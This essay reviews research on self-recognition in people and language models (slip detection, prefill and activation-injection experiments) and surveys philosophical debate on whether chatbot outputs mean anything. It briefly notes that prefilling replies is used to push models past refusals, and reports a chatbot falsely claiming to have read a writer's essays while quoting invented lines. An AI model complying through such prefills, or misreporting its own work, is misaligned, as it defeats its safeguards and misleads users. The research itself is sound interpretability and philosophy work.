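An assistant that questions an altered plan has to notice that one of the steps isn't its own. People do something similar with single words. The tenant might ring her landlord and say, "I'd like you to repair it, sorry, replace it." She takes back "repair" even though it makes sense, and a listener who heard only the first half wouldn't suspect a slip. If a model could take back words in this way, by comparing them with what it was going to say, it would have something that many people think models lack.

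*Errors in Imagined and Executed Typing* distinguishes typists who press the wrong key from typists who plan to type something that isn't in the text they are copying. Only those who pressed the wrong key can say they meant to type something else. Typists have many occasions to say so, since *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* puts the error rate at roughly 10% to 15% in typing, compared with less than 1% in speech.

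People can also judge that words weren't meant without knowing what the speaker intended. If someone added an insult to the tenant's letter, her friend could say that it didn't sound like her. The tenant could judge her own letter the same way, by asking whether she would have written the insult. To find out which method people and models use, researchers have to alter either the words or the record of what the speaker intended.

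### Hearing oneself say the wrong word

Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, interfered with the words people heard themselves say. Their Swedish-speaking participants took a Stroop test, in which the name of one colour appears in letters of another and people have to say the colour of the letters. If the word "green" appears in grey, the right answer is "grey". The two words sound alike in Swedish ("grön" and "grå"). The participants wore headphones that muffled their own voices and played back the sound from a microphone.

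The researchers secretly recorded each participant saying the two words. On four of the 250 items, software blocked the participant's voice as they spoke and played the wrong recording, so someone who said "grey" heard their own voice say "green". Participants then saw the question "What did you say?" on the screen. They saw the same question after four unaltered items, and almost always answered with the word they had said.

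The researchers analysed 155 exchanges from 78 people. When the recording started within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the spoken word, participants noticed 32% of the exchanges, and few were certain about what had happened. With worse timing, they noticed about 56%.

Participants missed 91 exchanges. In 35, they answered with the word they had heard. In 15, they corrected themselves, for example by saying "I mean grey". In 27, they gave the word they had actually said, but later explained that they had been correcting a mistake. The researchers therefore counted the inserted word as accepted in 85% of the missed exchanges, and could not classify the rest.

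Lind and colleagues conclude that speakers listen to themselves partly to find out what they mean. This fits Dennett's view that an intention can take shape while someone is speaking. It is harder to reconcile with Levelt's view, in which a speaker already has a finished message and so should notice a wrong word at once. A companion article, *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*, calls the process "self-comprehension".

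Other speech researchers disputed this in a commentary. They calculated that participants detected 73% of the exchanges, because they included those that came after a participant first noticed one, which the original analysis left out. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015) reply in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension* that people who have caught one exchange start looking for others, which speakers don't normally do. Using only each person's first exchange avoids this problem, and 38% of those were detected, although half of them were badly timed.

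The critics also point out that people normally hear their own voices partly through their bones, and suspect that a stranger's voice in the headphones might have caused the same confusion. Lind and colleagues accept that any sufficiently plausible voice might have this effect. The critics also think the Stroop test leaves people too little attention to monitor their speech. Lind and colleagues reply that the test makes monitoring unusually easy, because every item has a right answer that the participant has just seen.

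The reply is persuasive about the counting, but the experiment is better evidence about what people think they said than about what they think they meant. Someone who hears "green" and says "I mean grey" accepts that she said "green" but considers it a mistake. She still knows which word she intended, though she may be working it out from the colour on the screen. Ordinary conversation has no such colour to check. Lind and colleagues expect people to accept inserted words there too, but the experiment didn't test this.

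Typists are partly fooled in a similar way. *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* describes experiments in which Logan and Crump altered what appeared on typists' screens. The typists accepted blame for errors that the experimenters had inserted and didn't report real errors that had been corrected. But they slowed down only after errors they had really made, so some process in them was registering what their fingers had done, even though their reports followed the screen.

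### Invented reasons

The Lund group behind the speech experiment also studies choice blindness. People with choice blindness don't notice that an experimenter has swapped what they chose for something they rejected, and then give reasons for a choice they never made. Lind and colleagues take this research to show that people partly infer their own attitudes and can't rely on introspection to learn why they acted.

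The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often invent explanations of their own behaviour after the fact. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) read them as claiming that people can detect when something unusual has happened in their thinking, but then make up an account of what it was.

If this is right, the tenant's explanation of why she wrote "would like you to" instead of "want you to" may be no better than her friend's guess. That makes Anscombe's question "why?" harder to use as a test, for people as well as for models, and it means that a model that invents reasons for its words is doing something people also do. But someone can be wrong about why she asked for a new boiler and still be right that she meant to ask for one. Choice blindness is more troubling because people also lose track of what they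 chose.

### A word placed in a model's reply

A language model can't mishear itself, but other people can put words in its reply as if it had written them. Researchers call such words a prefill. Users sometimes prefill the start of an answer to get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used prefills to find out whether Anthropic's Claude models consult anything like an earlier intention:

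1. Lindsey gave the model an unrelated sentence and asked what word it thought about when it read the sentence.
2. Instead of letting the model answer, Lindsey filled in the reply "bread".
3. Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude Opus 4.1 said it was an accident.
4. Lindsey repeated the exchange, but added a pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it processed the sentence, before the reply. Now the model said that it had meant the word.

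Lindsey obtained the pattern by recording the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for 100 other words.

The third step alone would prove little, because any reader can see that "bread" is a strange answer. The fourth is more informative because the visible text before the model's verdict was the same both times. Someone judging only from the text would have given the same verdict twice, so the model's answer must have depended on its activations.

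Lindsey repeated the experiment with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Patterns for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so the model was not just confused by the interference. Adding the matching pattern after the prefill, while the model was processing the question about whether it had meant the word, did not work either. So the model seems to check the word against what it had computed before the reply. Lindsey suggests that it compares the word with its own earlier prediction, which for an assistant can serve as an intention because the software samples the assistant's words from those predictions.

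When the model accepted a word, it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In the bread example, the reason was so odd that the model later withdrew it. People do something similar in choice blindness experiments. Lind and colleagues, however, changed the word that speakers heard without altering their intentions, while Lindsey kept the word and changed the apparent record of the model's intention. For the tenant, the equivalent of Lindsey's change would be a false memory of having been about to say "repair".

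The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and weaker in most of the other models. Lindsey used only one wording of the question, and models don't have activations injected in normal use. The pattern for "bread" may also carry other meanings. Lindsey says the models still usually fail across all the paper's experiments, including several other tests of introspection.

The result could also mean that the added pattern changed what the sentence seemed to be about, because Lindsey added it where the model was processing the sentence. If the sentence seems to be about bread, "bread" is a reasonable answer, whatever the model had been going to say. Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities between recalling an earlier intention and working out from scratch what the answer should have been. The experiment shows that the model doesn't go only by the words on the page, but not how closely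 the stored information resembles an intention.

### Noticing that something is wrong

The speaker who said "toes" could also supply the word she meant, "fingers". Noticing only that something had gone wrong would be a lesser ability. Lederman and Mahowald tried to separate these abilities by repeating another of Lindsey's experiments. In it, the researcher tells a model that he may inject a "thought" into its activations, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. In Lindsey's version, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the thought about 20% of the time under the best conditions.

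Lederman and Mahowald tested two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the most favourable layer of the network, 54% of Qwen's coherent replies and 32% of Llama's reported an injection. No reply from either model reported one when nothing had been injected. The replies named the right concept much less often, at best 14% of the time for Qwen and 13% for Llama.

Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. A model with some access to the injected concept should make mistakes related to it, such as guessing "cake" for "bread". These guesses instead looked like the default output of a model asked for a word. They also came about 12 words into the reply, while correct answers came later, in some conditions after more than 40 words.

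In a further test, the researchers stopped the injection just before Qwen began its reply. Qwen still reported an injection about as often, but it mentioned the right concept far less. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without knowing its content. If the injection continues during the reply, it eventually pushes the model towards the right word, just as it would make the model talk about bread in any other conversation.

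Even a model's reports of detecting an injected thought need some caution, because injections can also make it say yes to other questions. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had been injected as to say that it had been. At a layer and strength where its reports about itself were more distinctive, it still said 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands, and it agreed in 16% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made these claims, so the researchers still believe that some of those reports were genuine.

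A tenant with only this ability could say that something in her sentence was wrong, but not that she had meant "replace". But the finding may not apply to Lindsey's prefill experiment, because the pattern there had to match the word, so the model must have used some information about content. Lindsey also found that the prefill effect and the detection of injected thoughts depended on different layers, which suggests that the two abilities work differently.

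### Greater certainty about one's own text

Injected activations are artificial, so it would be better to have a sign of recognition in ordinary use. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for one in the entropy of models' predictions:

H = −Σ p log p

The entropy H of a model's next-token prediction is a sum over every possible next token, and it is 0 when the model is certain of one. Researchers found that the entropy of post-trained models was three to four times lower on text the models had generated themselves (on-policy text) than on other text.

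On its own chat replies, Llama-3.1-70B had a median entropy of 0.02, which is close to certainty. On ordinary web pages the median was 1.74, about as uncertain as a choice among 5.7 equally likely tokens. But web pages differ from chat replies in much more than who wrote them, so G. and Lindsey had five models answer the same 20 questions, such as how aeroplanes stay in the sky, and then ran every answer through every model. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, which rules out the explanation that one model's text was easy for all of them to predict.

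The difference was negligible in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew to between 0.1 and 0.4 in models with about 70 billion. Base models didn't show it. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers published versions from each stage of training, the difference first appeared after training on example answers, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between answers extended it to text in the user's turn and text with no chat format. Training on problems with checkable answers then made it larger.

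This order is surprising because the examples and preferences did not come from the model's own attempts. Training a model on its own actions remedies its tendency to mistake them for evidence, but this kind of recognition doesn't require such training.

Part of the explanation is how surprising each token was when it arrived. The surprise of a token, S, is −log p, the same quantity as the training loss. Averaged over text sampled from the model's own predictions, it equals the entropy. G. and Lindsey added tokens of different probabilities to fixed texts and measured the entropy of the next prediction, H′. The results roughly followed a straight line:

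(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

The value of a, which measures how strongly surprise affects the next prediction, was similar in all conditions, but β was strongly negative in chats and close to zero elsewhere. With invented values of H = 2, a = 0.2 and, in a chat, β = −0.3, a token exactly as surprising as expected lowers the entropy to 1.4, and one twice as surprising lowers it only to 1.8. Outside a chat, with β = 0, the same tokens would give 2 and 2.4.

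Unexpected words make the model less certain, and a chat makes it more certain whether or not the word was expected. The researchers also found a pattern of activations that tracked surprise. Shifting the activations towards high surprise made the model's next predictions less certain, and shifting them towards low surprise made them more certain. Activations that tracked the uncertainty itself (entropy) had almost no such influence, although they were just as easy to find.

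### A topic settled before the first word

G. and Lindsey then asked whether a model settles on what to say before it begins, as Claude settled on some rhymes before starting a line. They gave Llama eight open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each. For every request, the post-trained model's answers covered a narrower range of topics than the base model's.

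They also prefilled answers with openings such as "Haggis is", which Llama had written itself when asked to describe haggis. The rest of the answer had lower entropy when the opening followed that request than when it followed the open request for a food. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because many foods were still likely until "Haggis is" narrowed the choice. For the post-trained model, the same words seem to have conflicted with a topic it already favoured.

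The last experiment tested whether Llama's explicit reports depend on such a topic. The researchers told the model there was a 50% chance that someone had written the start of its answer, and asked it to answer the question and then judge whether someone had. Before it gave its verdict, they replaced the stored activations for the user's request, which the model uses as it writes, with those from a different request. They did not change the answer.

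In one version, Llama named a food in response to the open request, without a prefill, and would normally have answered that its response was not prefilled. When the researchers substituted the stored activations from "Describe haggis", it answered that the response was prefilled. They could produce this false alarm for all eight topics, though the right moment to make the replacement varied. In the reverse version, they prefilled "Haggis is" after the open request, and Llama correctly answered that the response was prefilled. When they substituted the activations from "Describe haggis", it stopped giving that answer. Across the five topics tested this way, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth.

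The replacement worked even after Llama had finished its answer and was about to analyse it, so the model seems to compare the answer with the stored topic only when it has to give a verdict. The comparison didn't use the activations that track surprise. The verdict stayed the same when the researchers replaced only those activations, and changed when they replaced all the others.

Llama thus responds in two separate ways to text it did not write, much as Logan and Crump's typists did. Its certainty changes as it writes, and its report comes from a later check. Like people, it may also explain its reports badly. In one published transcript, Llama cited a first sentence that was "a bit more poetic" than usual as evidence that its answer about a colour had been prefilled. The instructions had suggested looking at style, but the replacement experiments show that the topic can determine whether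 Llama reports a prefill.

G. and Lindsey describe the stored topic as the model's intention. But the activations they substituted came from a request that names haggis, so they may have changed Llama's representation of the request. Anyone who saw a request about haggis answered with text about pizza might suspect tampering. The activations at the request are also the same every time the model processes it, so they can't record whether Llama picked pizza or apples on a particular occasion. At most, they encode a strong leaning towards some topics. A better test would use two open requests that lead the model to different foods without naming either.

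### From simulation to "enaction"

On a popular view, a base model simulates the characters in its training text without identifying with any of them. G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training changes this, because it shapes only what the assistant says and often selects those words for their results. A model trained this way might come to "enact" the assistant, which means recognising that its own internal states determine the assistant's words and that those words will become its input. Such a model would benefit from recognising its own text, settling on a topic early, and being fairly certain of its next word, so that random sampling didn't divert it.

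The results fit these expectations, but familiarity could also explain much of the evidence. A model mostly generates tokens to which it gave a high probability, so its text contains few surprises. Even the base model became more certain as it continued text sampled at a low temperature, which favours probable tokens. G. and Lindsey propose that post-training may start a cascade, in which greater confidence in the assistant's turn produces less surprising text, which makes the model more confident still. All of this could happen without the model representing the words as its own.

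They also told Llama to write as other characters, such as a pirate or a scientist, and to process the resulting text as the same character or a different one. Its entropy was lowest when the two characters matched, and lowest of all for the ordinary assistant. That could mean that the model identifies with the assistant, or that it has had far more training on how the assistant writes.

Greater certainty is also an ambiguous sign of agency. The model that opened a box at random and concluded that the prize was inside also became more certain after choosing, because it failed to treat the choice as its own. Lower entropy shows that a model responds differently to its own text, but not that it treats its words as choices rather than evidence.

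G. and Lindsey say they don't know how models recognize their own text, or how the ability arises in training. They ran several of their experiments on only one model, Llama-3.1-70B, and all the models they tested were much less capable than the best available. The requests were also simple, whereas an assistant doing a long task has to handle its own words mixed with files, search results and messages from other people.

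### Whether a word fits and where it came from

A standard language model can recognise its own words only by how well they match what it would have written. The network receives each token in the same form whether software sampled it or someone typed it. If a user prefills exactly what the model would have written, the activations will be the same as if the model had written it, so introspection could not reveal the difference.

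Conversely, a model can disown a word it produced. Suppose it gives "replace" a probability of 0.95 and "repair" 0.02, and the software happens to draw "repair". If the tenant asks whether it meant that, it may well answer no. This is quite like her own slip on the phone, since in Levelt's theory chance also plays a part in how people choose words. She had certainly said "repair", but she disowned it because it didn't fit what she was going to say.

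People also have some information about where their words came from. The typists who slowed down after real errors were responding to what their fingers had done. But if the tenant is about to type "Christmas" and her friend leans over and types it first, the letter contains the word she meant even though she didn't type it. If her own finger slips and she types "Christmad", she didn't mean what she typed. Whether she meant a word depends on how it fits her intention, so being able to judge only by fit doesn't disqualify a model from telling which words it meant.

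But a word can also fail to fit an expectation. When the tenant says "repair" by mistake, her landlord may be as surprised as she is if he expected "replace". He then revises his view of what she wants, while she corrects the word. A model that treated an inserted word only as evidence about what comes next would be responding as the landlord does.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about newer models. The researchers first found harmless questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it would choose independent games or blockbusters. They then inserted text in which the model appeared to favour the other option. When asked whether the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on how they were made, and never denied writing text it had written.

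In other settings, the models relied on cues that any reader could have used. Some were more likely to disown text in a different style, and some were more likely to claim programming work that succeeded than work that failed. When researchers only asked the models to continue a conversation, the models almost never mentioned that someone had replaced their earlier words.

Yet models often returned to their own preference without saying that anything was wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in about a quarter of the cases where the inserted reasoning favoured the other option. The tenant does the same when she goes back from "repair" to "replace", and someone merely predicting how the inserted reasoning would end would not. But she returns to something she had decided to say on this occasion. The model may only have a general preference for independent games, which it would express whenever asked,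 without having formed an intention for this particular reply.

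## Whether text needs an intention behind it to have meaning

Suppose a language model intends nothing by the boiler letter, and software emails it to the landlord before the tenant has read it. The landlord will probably still call an engineer. Some philosophers would say he has read an ordinary English sentence about replacing a boiler, even if nobody meant anything by it. Others would say he has read marks that only look like English. Anyone who infers from the model's lack of intentions that its words are meaningless relies on the second view, which needs its own argument.

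### Grice's three intentions

The argument usually starts from an article that Grice published in 1957. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe how much of the philosophy of language has since built on it. In Grice's analysis, the tenant means something by her letter if she writes it intending that:

1. the landlord respond in a certain way, for example by coming to believe that she wants a new boiler;
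2. he recognise that she intends this response;
3. his recognising it be part of his reason for responding that way.

Philosophers call this combination a communicative intention. The first part alone isn't enough. The tenant might leave a bill for electric heaters where the landlord will find it, hoping he concludes that the boiler has failed again. Because she conceals that she wants him to believe this, she hasn't told him anything. The third part excludes a different case, in which she takes him to the boiler and points at the water pouring out. He will recognise what she wants him to believe, but he would believe it anyway because he can see the leak. When he reads the letter, almost his only reason to believe it is that she is evidently trying to tell him something.

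Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have Gricean intentions. Post-training rewards replies of the kind that judges prefer, and judges may like certain words regardless of what they convey. It doesn't directly reward changing what a particular user believes, let alone doing so through the user's recognition of an intention. This makes Gricean intentions in a model doubtful but doesn't rule them out, because training doesn't settle everything about what the trained system does.

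Grice's analysis concerns what a speaker means, but a sentence also has a meaning in English, and the two can differ. Stone and Stojnić imagine a doctor who by mistake sends a nurse a message intended for the doctor's child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm". If the nurse tests a patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed the doctor's instructions, although the doctor did not mean that she should test anyone.

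Grice hoped to explain what a sentence means in terms of what speakers mean by it. Even if he was right, it doesn't follow that every use of a sentence needs its own intention. "Replace it" could get its meaning from the millions of people who have meant something by it, and keep that meaning when a model writes it. To show that the boiler letter is meaningless, a philosopher has to show that each use needs its own intention.

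### A poem in the sand

The literary theorists Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels argued in their 1982 essay *Against Theory* that text needs an intention behind it to have meaning. They imagine a walker on a beach who finds a verse by Wordsworth in the sand. A wave then leaves the next verse. According to Bewes, in *What if?*, they see only two possibilities. Either some agent, such as the poet's ghost or the sea itself, intended the verse, or nobody did and the marks merely resemble words. Katz (2023), in *Presence in Language Learning Models*, quotes their conclusion that a text's meaning is "simply identical to the author's intended meaning".

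They were arguing against a long tradition in literary criticism. In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley held that a poet's intention is no standard for judging the poem, and that readers should look at what the words mean in the language, not at the poet's diary. Roland Barthes went further in *The Death of the Author* (1967), describing a text as a fabric of quotations from earlier writing that comes together in the reader. But Wimsatt and Beardsley took it for granted that a poem's words come out of somebody's head, and they accepted that the author's intention is a cause of the poem, so their view doesn't tell us whether the wave has left a poem.

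Bewes thinks that intentions contribute to a work's meaning without determining it. He cites Toni Morrison, who in *Playing in the Dark* finds the history of Africans and African Americans in works by Edgar Allan Poe and Ernest Hemingway, whatever those authors intended. Michaels replies that all reading is reading for intention, so there is no alternative method to choose. Bewes suspects that this makes "intention" a very broad term. One of Michaels's supporters allows that an intention can be a purpose found in the work itself rather than an event in the artist's mind. By that definition, the verse left by the wave would seem to have an intention too.

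Katz, who writes about the teaching of writing, raises the case of a student who imitates academic prose by stitching together phrases that sound right to her. Her teacher may be able to explain what she was doing better than anyone, but the student wouldn't recognise the explanation as what she intended. It is then hard to say in what sense the meaning the teacher found is identical to the student's intention.

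The wave poem came up again in June 2023 in *Again Theory*, Critical Inquiry's forum on language models. As Katz notes, Knapp and Michaels's view implies that ChatGPT's output isn't really text, and that anyone who finds meaning in it is under an illusion. In *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, Ted Underwood draws nearly the opposite lesson. To him, language models seem to support the twentieth-century thesis that language is a system that shapes what people can think, not just a vehicle for their thoughts. Crooked Timber's *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025) makes a similar case. But Underwood also argues that if authors were as dead as Barthes claimed, training a model to predict the next word would have been enough, and nobody would have needed to turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT.

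The wave is a poor stand-in for a language model. It has no intentions, but it also has no connection with English, so its marks match Wordsworth's words only by coincidence. People who judge the marks meaningless could be responding to either fact. A model's sentences are not a coincidence, because the model learned from a vast amount of English. Stone and Stojnić agree that a wave that traced "Spain" in the sand would not have written a word, but they hold that a chatbot that outputs "Spain" has written one.

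### The octopus and the bat

The recent dispute about language models began with a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagine an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people on separate islands. It learns which messages tend to follow which, and takes over one side of the conversation. It manages small talk, but when the person at the other end is attacked by a bear and asks for help, it can't send a useful reply. Bender and Koller treat meaning as a relation between words and communicative intentions, and argue that a system can't learn this relation from the words alone.

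Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied that a model can learn how concepts such as safe and dangerous relate to one another, and that these relations are already part of the concepts' meaning. *Denotation Without Answerability*, by anotherpanacea, gives the example of a model that had learned such relations and could at least ask what colour the bear was before advising anyone to climb a tree. Today's assistants do far better than the octopus, in large part because their training text includes plenty of advice about bears. The octopus story therefore doesn't show what models can do, though its conclusion about what their words mean could still be right.

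Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend a stronger conclusion with a short argument:

1. A sentence has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced it had certain intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models lack these.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

In the main example, a woman called Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Here "bat" could mean a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. If Sita believes that an animal is stuck there and speaks to express that belief, then she has said that an animal is stuck there.

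In the important case, Sita mistakes a sports bat in the window for an animal and says the sentence. Everyone else can see that it is a sports bat, so they naturally suppose that she is talking about the sports bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that what she said is false, though it would have been true if her listeners' interpretation had settled the meaning. They conclude that her intention helps to determine what her words literally mean, even when her listeners have good reason to interpret her differently.

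The judgement seems right, but something other than an intention could explain it. In theories of speech like Levelt's, Sita's thought of an animal selects one of two entries in her mental dictionary that sound the same. Stone and Stojnić argue that this selection determines which word she has used. She selected the word for the animal, so her sentence is false on their account too.

The two explanations lead to different conclusions when someone makes a slip of the tongue. Suppose a speaker means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats". Stone and Stojnić point out that she has said something false and would lose the point in a quiz, so her words had their ordinary meaning without the matching intention. This is a good objection to the idea that people must intend each word they use. It is weaker against the first premise as a whole, because she was still trying to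 tell the quizmaster something in English, and a model might not be trying to tell anybody anything.

### From ambiguity to meaning in general

Many sentences without an ambiguous word also need something to complete them. Suppose Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall. "Malik is quite tall" is true if Sita is comparing him with other boys his age, and false if she is comparing him with people in general. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" could be either woman. In the tenant's letter, "it" could be the boiler or the thermostat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that when a model writes the letter, there is no fact about which one "it" refers to.

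Stone and Stojnić reply that rules of English often determine what a pronoun refers to. They cite a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers feel that the writer has used the wrong pronoun for Reagan, even when the writer obviously meant Thatcher, which would make perfect sense. Apparently a rule links a pronoun in the second half of such a comparison to the name in the same position in the first half, and the speaker's intention can't override it.

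But the rule applies only if the sentence draws a comparison, which is sometimes unclear. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", Liz may have poked Stanley as well, or she may have poked Phil because of what he did. The rule gives an answer for each reading, so intentions determine less than Hattiangadi and Schoubye suppose, but something other than the rule still has to determine which reading applies.

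They also argue that every word depends on a speaker's intention for its meaning. Sounds and marks get their meaning only from conventions, which vary from place to place, so a speaker has to be following one set and not another. When Sita says "There is something in the boot," the sentence is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English, and her intention determines which variety she is speaking. But she can't use "boot" for part of a car in Toronto if she has no reason to expect anyone to understand.

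The intentions Hattiangadi and Schoubye have in mind are implicit. They consist in connections between what someone represents internally and what she says. Sita implicitly intends to talk about an animal if her thought about an animal explains why she said "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't think people consciously form such intentions before each word. A small child can use "boot" correctly without having the concept of a convention.

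### Why a model might lack these intentions

To support the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with how a model receives text. Software first divides the text into tokens, which are strings of characters chosen because they are frequent, not because they are units of meaning. Each token then gets a vector (a list of numbers), and "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about the animal or the sports equipment. The same network design can also process proteins or brain scans, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that a model has any way of representing that its vectors stand for words.

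They add that training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next token. This argument makes the same inference from training to function, to which people are a counterexample, and it leaves out what post-training rewards.

For their last reason, they compare how Sita and a model would answer someone who wants to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. Sita remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street and that the university is nearby, and she expresses what she remembers. A model's answer depends partly on random sampling. Sita may also choose freely among several wordings, but they all make the same claim, whereas the tokens available to the model may lead to different and even inconsistent claims. This difference is real when a model is uncertain about the answer, but it matters less when nearly all the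 probability goes to one answer, as it often does when an assistant continues its own text.

The point about vectors is the most relevant to the bat, but it describes only the model's first step, before attention brings in information from the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić explain that training leads the model to treat the senses of "racket" differently, because it predicts better if it shifts the word's vector one way when the surrounding words include "tennis" and "serve", and another way when they include "din" and "banging". They cite studies which found that language models do generally distinguish the senses of a word like this.

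A state that distinguished the senses of "bat" could meet much of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of an implicit intention, if it also caused the model to write the word. The "accountant" features that Hanna and Ameisen suppressed come close to such a cause, though they might represent only the upcoming word, not a kind of person. To test this with "bat", researchers would have to alter the represented sense before the model writes the word and check whether the rest of the sentence changes to fit.

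Even a clear result might not satisfy Hattiangadi and Schoubye. They argue that any set of vectors has many possible interpretations, so a model could separate two uses of "bat" without anything making one of them about animals. Something other than the vectors would have to connect that use to animals.

### Meaning from a community

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) look to the history of words for the connection between them and what they refer to. They compare two ways of encountering the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants happen to trace it in the sand. In the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends it in a text message. Luke's message is about Peano, and it is false because Gödel proved the result, while the ants' trail isn't about Peano or anyone else.

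Suppose everything Luke believes about Peano comes from one mistaken sentence, whose description fits only Gödel. If Luke uses Peano's name in a message, the message is still about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen say this is because Luke picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. Likewise, someone who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false if she points to an elm and calls it a beech, because she relies on experts to settle what the word refers to.

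A model's training text consists of words with histories of this kind, and Mandelkern and Linzen think those histories can connect a word to the world even if the model has no access to them. They therefore reject the octopus argument's premise that the model receives only bare forms. Whether a model's words do refer depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community. Mandelkern and Linzen think its ordinary use of language is some evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have proved that its words refer.

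They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only by text, through a screen that responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!", most people would accept that he had joined our linguistic community. The case is good evidence that someone could use words meaningfully without having seen what they refer to, but weaker evidence that intentions don't matter, because Izzy presumably wants to get out.

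Hattiangadi and Schoubye have two answers. The first comes from Saul Kripke, whose work Mandelkern and Linzen build on. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark has also picked up the name from other people, but she isn't using it to talk about the emperor. Kripke concluded that a speaker borrows a name's reference only if she intends to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that such an intention might be necessary, as long as a child could have it, and leave open whether models have it.

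The second answer is that a general intention to speak as the community does wouldn't be enough, because English speakers use "bat" for both an animal and a piece of sports equipment. This is a strong objection to relying on history alone, but a weaker one to combining history with a model's ability to distinguish the two senses. The community's usage would supply both meanings, and the model's internal state would select one.

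Before *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever proposed a purely causal account in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). On this account, a name in a system's output refers to the main causal source of the information the system associates with that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so if the boxer Muhammad Ali is the main source for the name, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score will be talking about the boxer. This is a problem if the model has only one body of information for the name, but a model that uses context to distinguish two kinds of racket can presumably use it to distinguish two Muhammads.

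Hattiangadi and Schoubye's deepest objection rests on another thought experiment, in which a community produces exactly the same texts as English speakers, but in a language whose words mean very different things. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. They infer that models respond to statistical patterns that accompany meaning, not to meaning itself.

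But two people can also be in the same internal state and mean different things by a word. Mandelkern and Linzen cite Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Even before anyone there knows any chemistry, their word "water" refers to that liquid and not to ours. So identical internal states don't show that a word lacks a reference. The comparison is limited, because people who used "bat" for clouds would look up when they heard it, whereas a model that only reads and writes text would behave the same either way. A model that also learns from labelled pictures would behave differently.

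### Borrowed meaning and pretended meaning

If a chatbot's sentences are meaningless, it is puzzling that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply the meaning themselves. If Sita found an ant trail that spelled "A bat is stuck in the window", she would automatically read "bat" in one sense, such as the animal, even though she would admit that the trail had no meaning. In effect, she would be pretending that a competent English speaker had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz" meaning.

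On this view, readers do the same with chatbots and benefit from it. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot replies that a bat can, she takes "bat" to refer to the animal because the reply is relevant and likely to be true only on that reading. She learns something, even though there is no fact about which kind of bat the reply was about.

Stone and Stojnić think this makes it too hard to criticise chatbots. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It assured her that it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had never written. They argue that to call its statements false, we have to take the sentences to mean what they ordinarily mean. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe chatbots' errors as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation, so they can make much the same complaint.

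If people only pretend that a chatbot writes English, it is harder to explain why doing so often tells them which train to take. Pretending that ants write English hardly ever would. In a 2024 paper, Lederman and Mahowald compared language models to photocopiers, which have no intentions either. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* still means what Carson wrote. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the photocopy has meaning, because the machine preserves the text that Carson's intentions made meaningful, but they deny that a model preserves the meaning of its training text in the same way.

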